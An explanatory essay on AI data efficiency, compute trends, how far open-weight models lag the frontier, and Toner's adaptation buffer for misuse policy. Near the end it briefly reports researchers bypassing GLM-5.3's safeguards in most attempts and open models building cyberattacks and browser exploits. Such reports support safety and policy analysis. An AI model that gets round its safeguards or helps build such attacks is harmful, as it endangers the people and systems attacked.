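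*Pre-training under infinite compute* examines what a developer could achieve with no limit on compute but only 200 million tokens (coincidentally about as much language as Patel's young adult has encountered). The researchers assumed that compute would keep growing much faster than the supply of web text. They combined repeated passes over the data with larger models and stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. They also trained several models independently and pooled their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that the best combination would need 5.17 times less data than their baseline. A single model one-eighth the size of the pooled group kept 83 percent of the benefit of pooling.

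Other researchers run contests in training with limited data. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a "slow run" contest that rewards using extra compute to get the most from a fixed dataset. Its official solution also trains a group of models and compresses them into one. In BabyLM, entrants to the strictest track may use only 10 million words. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report that an automated research system produced the leading entry in that track in September 2026, partly by adding compact restatements of the training text. The score rose from 42.02 to 42.25 between the system's two generations of models.

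A fivefold reduction in data is substantial for a developer who is running out of text, but it is far smaller than Patel's ratio of 50,000 or more. The experiments are also small, and the researchers only predict that the reduction will hold for larger datasets. The results fit Hwang's 2020 observation that methods which need less data tend to use more compute, so a laboratory short of both gets much less out of these methods.

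Patel and Han instead measured savings in compute, which are easy to misread as gains in data efficiency. They took a typical public model design and a typical public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on various pairings of design and collection. By 2025, better collections had cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the improvement in the collections came from better selection, for example by a program that predicts which pages will help a model learn.

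The result supports Patel's view that data has driven progress, at least in small models, but it measures savings in computation, not in words of training data. He and Han also warn that large models may gain less from careful data selection, and that better designs probably mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

### What OpenAI's loss figures can and cannot settle

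Frontier companies might provide better evidence, but they rarely publish such figures. OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on company code that the models had not trained on. Pachocki treats a language model as a compressor of text and argues that tracking how well it compresses is the key to understanding progress in AI.

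The measure, log-perplexity, is the same kind of loss as in the Chinchilla formula. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore rose from about 37 percent to 47 percent.

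Most of that gain is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. It also mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how the models split text into tokens.

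The charts cannot show whether the sevenfold acceleration is the breakthrough in data efficiency that Patel thinks is missing, because they plot loss against date. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute, more text, better text or a better method, and the charts do not separate these causes. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Even that chart would not show whether data efficiency had improved unless OpenAI also stated how many tokens each model had trained on.

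LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration happened because OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute that had become available in the meantime. The user offers this as an ordinary explanation that any alternative should improve on, without claiming to know that it is true. If it is true, the acceleration came mainly from compute and delayed engineering, and better use of data contributed an unknown amount.

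### CSET's later work, and a small data institute in Beijing

CSET later gave more attention to compute and talent, the two obstacles that the brief had put in an endnote. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser argued that the compute behind the largest models could not keep growing at its recent pace for long, because of cost, chip supply and the difficulty of making so many chips work together. For *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), Musser and other CSET researchers surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, who tended to see talent as a tighter constraint than compute. The survey covered the whole field, so it is weak evidence about the few companies that train frontier models, where a shortage of compute may matter most.

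CSET also found a Chinese organisation that had taken the small data idea further than the brief did. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020 with state backing, openly aims to build artificial general intelligence. CSET reports that it has chosen to pursue "small data, big task" research, which draws on the study of the brain and human cognition, rather than build massive language models like those of OpenAI and Google. Its head, Zhu Songchun, previously did research at the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI has recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities, several of whom trained under US government programmes.

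Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. CSET thinks that his earlier work, professional network and openness to other methods lend the project credibility. That judgement is about people and plans, and the institute has less to show in results. Its best-known demonstration is Tong Tong, a virtual child in a simulated home, which BIGAI presented in January 2024 and compared to a three- or four-year-old. The demonstration does not show how much data the system needed, or whether the approach could rival a language model on useful work.

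In 2020, Hwang urged democracies to fund research on learning from less data, and a Chinese state-backed institute began similar research the same year. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) later described wider Chinese interest in such methods. If one of them succeeds, China, which Lee called the Saudi Arabia of data, could be among the first countries to need less data.

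## Who gains when AI needs less data and money: from the 2020 model to the evidence of 2026

A new method for training strong models on far less data would not necessarily close the gap between companies with huge datasets and companies with small ones, because both could use it. Tucker and colleagues made this argument in 2020, the year before the brief. They found it "only partially correct" that better data efficiency, meaning better performance from a given amount of training data, would expose data-rich firms to more competition.

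### Why efficiency can help the firm that is already ahead

Tucker and colleagues treat performance as a curve that rises with the amount of data and eventually flattens. Greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less data, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that each actor gets better performance from the data it already has. The hopeful view of smaller organisations in the brief depends on the access effect, but the performance effect also benefits the largest firms, which may earn more from it.

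Firms with a lot of data can gain more from the same improvement in AI because they usually have more customers and the products to profit from it. A system that raises users' engagement by 5 percent is worth more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand. In a winner-take-all market, where nearly everyone picks the best service, a gain that all firms share leaves the ranking unchanged, so the leader keeps the market. Thresholds can also favour the leader. Nobody can sell self-driving cars to the public until they are safe enough, so an improvement that gets only one or two firms to that level makes the market more concentrated.

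Tucker and colleagues argue that a leader with accuracy close to 100 percent can still gain a lot from small improvements. If a system succeeds at each task with probability p, the expected number of tasks before its first failure is p/(1 − p). Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent raises that number from 99 to 999, which matters a great deal to a customer who needs long runs without errors.

### An illustration with two firms

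Suppose, for illustration, that a system's error rate is d^(−1/4), where d is the number of training examples. A large firm has 1,000,000 examples and a small firm has 10,000. A new method makes each example as useful as 16 were before. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so both firms' error rates halve.

Tucker and colleagues also model efficiency another way, as if every developer had received the same amount of extra data. They think this model may suit transfer learning. In the last row of the table, each firm gets the equivalent of 150,000 more examples.

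| Situation | Large firm's error | Small firm's error | Large firm's expected tasks before a failure | Small firm's expected tasks before a failure | Gap in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.2% | 10.0% | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| Each example worth 16 | 1.6% | 5.0% | 62 | 19 | 43 |
| 150,000 examples added | 3.1% | 5.0% | 32 | 19 | 13 |

When each example becomes worth 16, the access effect is large. Reaching the small firm's old error rate of 10 percent now takes only 625 examples, so firms with very little data can enter the market. The gap in error rates between the small and large firms halves, but the gap in the average number of tasks their systems complete before a failure doubles, from about 22 to 43. Who benefits depends on how reliable a system customers need. If they need one that averages 15 tasks before a failure, the small firm can now compete with the large one. If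 they need 50, the large firm can now serve them, but the small firm still can't.

When both firms receive the same extra data, the small firm gets nearly all the benefit. This supports the brief's choice to back transfer learning, at least where the small firm can obtain a suitable model to adapt.

### The same effects in compute

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applied the two effects to developers' spending on compute. Hardware prices determine how many calculations a developer can buy, and algorithms determine how much performance those calculations produce. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better over time. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

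The biggest investors therefore reach each new ability first, and others reach it later at lower cost. Pilz and colleagues add that the leaders have tended to widen the gap by raising their spending faster than everyone else and by keeping some of their better algorithms secret. Anthropic's recent spending fits that pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

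Pilz and colleagues expect smaller actors to catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress there is worth little. The apparent conflict with the reliability argument of Tucker and colleagues disappears if the ceiling that matters is usefulness, which depends on the task. An increase from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy may be worthless for sorting post but valuable for a system that has to complete a thousand steps in a row.

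If a leading developer publishes its model's parameters, others get the ability without paying to train anything, and the developer cannot take the model back.

### Toner's adaptation buffer and the case for nonproliferation

In 2025, Helen Toner, co-author of the 2021 brief, applied this reasoning to AI misuse. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. Frontier targets cover the most capable systems of the day, which keep getting more expensive to train. Fixed-capability targets cover every system that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Frontier targets are practical because few organisations can afford the necessary computing clusters. Fixed-capability targets get harder to meet every year because the cost of matching a given ability falls quickly once someone has reached it.

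Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner argues against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing the parameters of models that could be misused, and building safeguards into the models themselves. Such policies are based on the premises that some groups will certainly attempt mass attacks, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions. Toner accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion that the only answer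 is to keep the models from spreading, because she thinks that would fail and require ever more intrusive surveillance.

Toner's alternative to nonproliferation is to use the "adaptation buffer", the time between when an ability first appears in a frontier model and when it reaches models that anyone can get. During that time, governments and companies could strengthen the defences of power and water companies, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, including delays before developers release open models. Her disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation is therefore about permanent restriction, and she suspects that many of them would settle for a delay of a year or two.

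The case for stricter control is strongest where an ability spreads faster than people can build defences against it. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may heavily favour attackers, even when defenders have better models. Toner concedes that a buffer could be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much more dangerous.

In 2021 Toner and her co-authors presented easier access as a benefit to smaller organisations. Her later argument relies on the same effect but considers people who would use that access to do harm. It is compatible with the earlier argument and fills a gap in it. She also treats compute as something governments can still control at the frontier, which is consistent with the brief's endnote on the obstacles smaller actors face. She had never made that claim about data.

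### How long the buffer is

Most attempts to measure the buffer use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest earlier date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

That test is lenient, because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of repeated resamplings of the test results. Requiring a higher score outright raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

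Others have used different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did the same for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch's own figure for hacking (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Raschka (2026) used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

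| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 3 months |

AISI and Epoch measured the gap in hacking differently, so their figures don't necessarily show that open models fell further behind between July and October. AISI compared release dates, while Epoch measured how old the matching closed models were in October, when GLM-5.3 had already been public for about a month or more. Counting the time since release makes the gap larger. In Raschka's numbers, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November and 93 days behind a month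 later, simply because time had passed.

AISI's estimate of a 4-month lag comes from 70 short tasks. Its 7-month estimate comes from a simulated company network, where an attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open models may therefore be weaker at sustained work than at separate skills, although AISI ran fewer of the long tests and has less confidence in them. For most of 2025, the lag on AISI's tests had been 6 to 10 months.

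All of these figures probably understate the true lag. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. Companies also sometimes hold back finished models, so a lag measured from public releases misses the time when only the developer had the ability. However, people who test open models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version, which would overstate the lag.

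Even with generous corrections, the buffer is usually less than a year, and it is also short on ordinary hardware. Toner wrote that an ability often takes a couple of years to move from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the lag for models that run on a consumer graphics card at a year or less. A power company can install updates in that time but could hardly replace its control systems.

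### What the 13-fold fall in price covers

Money is the other barrier to access. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

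The rate varies by task and over time. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. They fall fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a given score, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Earlier estimates differed even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

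This is the price of running a model, and it is weak evidence of the cost of training one. It also isn't the full price of finished work, because a company that uses AI also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results. A reader of the Epoch article adds that AI companies are losing money, so part of the fall in price may come from investors' subsidies.

In Epoch's main example, OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies are cutting their own costs too. Who supplies the cheap model matters little to an ordinary customer but a lot to someone planning a crime, because OpenAI can monitor and ban its users, while nobody can do that to a person running a downloaded model.

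### How followers catch up: distillation, skill or efficiency

If models still learn as inefficiently as Patel believes, it is hard to see how companies with far less compute can follow the leaders so closely. He attributes this to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. The follower then needs neither the leader's experts nor its long and costly search for what works, because the outputs already contain much of what they produced.

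Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's capability index in January 2026, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Distillation could explain a difference that large, but so could better algorithms, better data or a combination of these.

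The followers, like the leaders, were training on more text, so less data is not the explanation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and that by 2025 recent models used 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, prefers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's success. In his post *GLM-5.3*, he writes that the company and its university partners have worked on the same line of models since 2021, longer than almost anyone in the industry, and are very good at it.

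Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security partners, so Z.ai is unlikely to have had many of its outputs to train on. Yet within five months of that release, GLM-5.3 showed a similar ability to build complete cyberattacks, Anthropic's own researchers report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). This counts against the idea that a developer must copy a particular model to catch up with it. It does not rule out distillation, because Z.ai could have trained on outputs from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had put on general sale in April and which scores slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch's hacking index.

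None of these measurements isolates how much distillation contributes, so Patel's explanation is plausible but unproven. If distillation contributes most, a company can lengthen the buffer by limiting who may use its best model, though it will lose sales. Such limits will lengthen the buffer only a little if skill and published research contribute most. In either case, a follower that depends on distillation still needs a leader to learn from, which fits the prediction of Pilz and colleagues that abilities spread while the same few developers reach them first.

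### States, smaller firms and attackers

Most countries, companies and criminals will never train a frontier model. They gain by using models that others have trained, so they depend on what those developers decide to sell or release.

Compute is distributed far more unequally among states than access to models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. China's best open model is about three months behind the American frontier by Raschka's measure, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, is about six months behind. A government with no AI industry can therefore run a fairly recent model on its own machines, but it has no guarantee of getting the next one, because a Chinese or American developer could stop publishing its models' parameters at any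 time.

Smaller firms have gained as customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune, at a fraction of the cost. Investors worry that models will become a commodity. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks in Epoch's trial of AI on its own office work, which is a reason to doubt that they will. The difference probably depends on how much ability the customer needs. A small firm can now buy an older level of ability cheaply from several suppliers if that is good enough, but the leaders can still charge customers who want the most reliable system available.

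Attackers benefit from the same low prices. In AISI's tests, a full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in a real automated attack on Taiwan's government.

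Defenders can use these models too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The article adds that the White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews of frontier models reportedly leave out open-source ones. In Toner's terms, the reviews cover a frontier target, but much of the danger from criminals is a fixed-capability problem.

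Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was close to a trial of the adaptation buffer. Fasano and colleagues say it let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But users aren't protected from a flaw until they install the repair, and attackers can use the repair to locate the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 analyzed Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.
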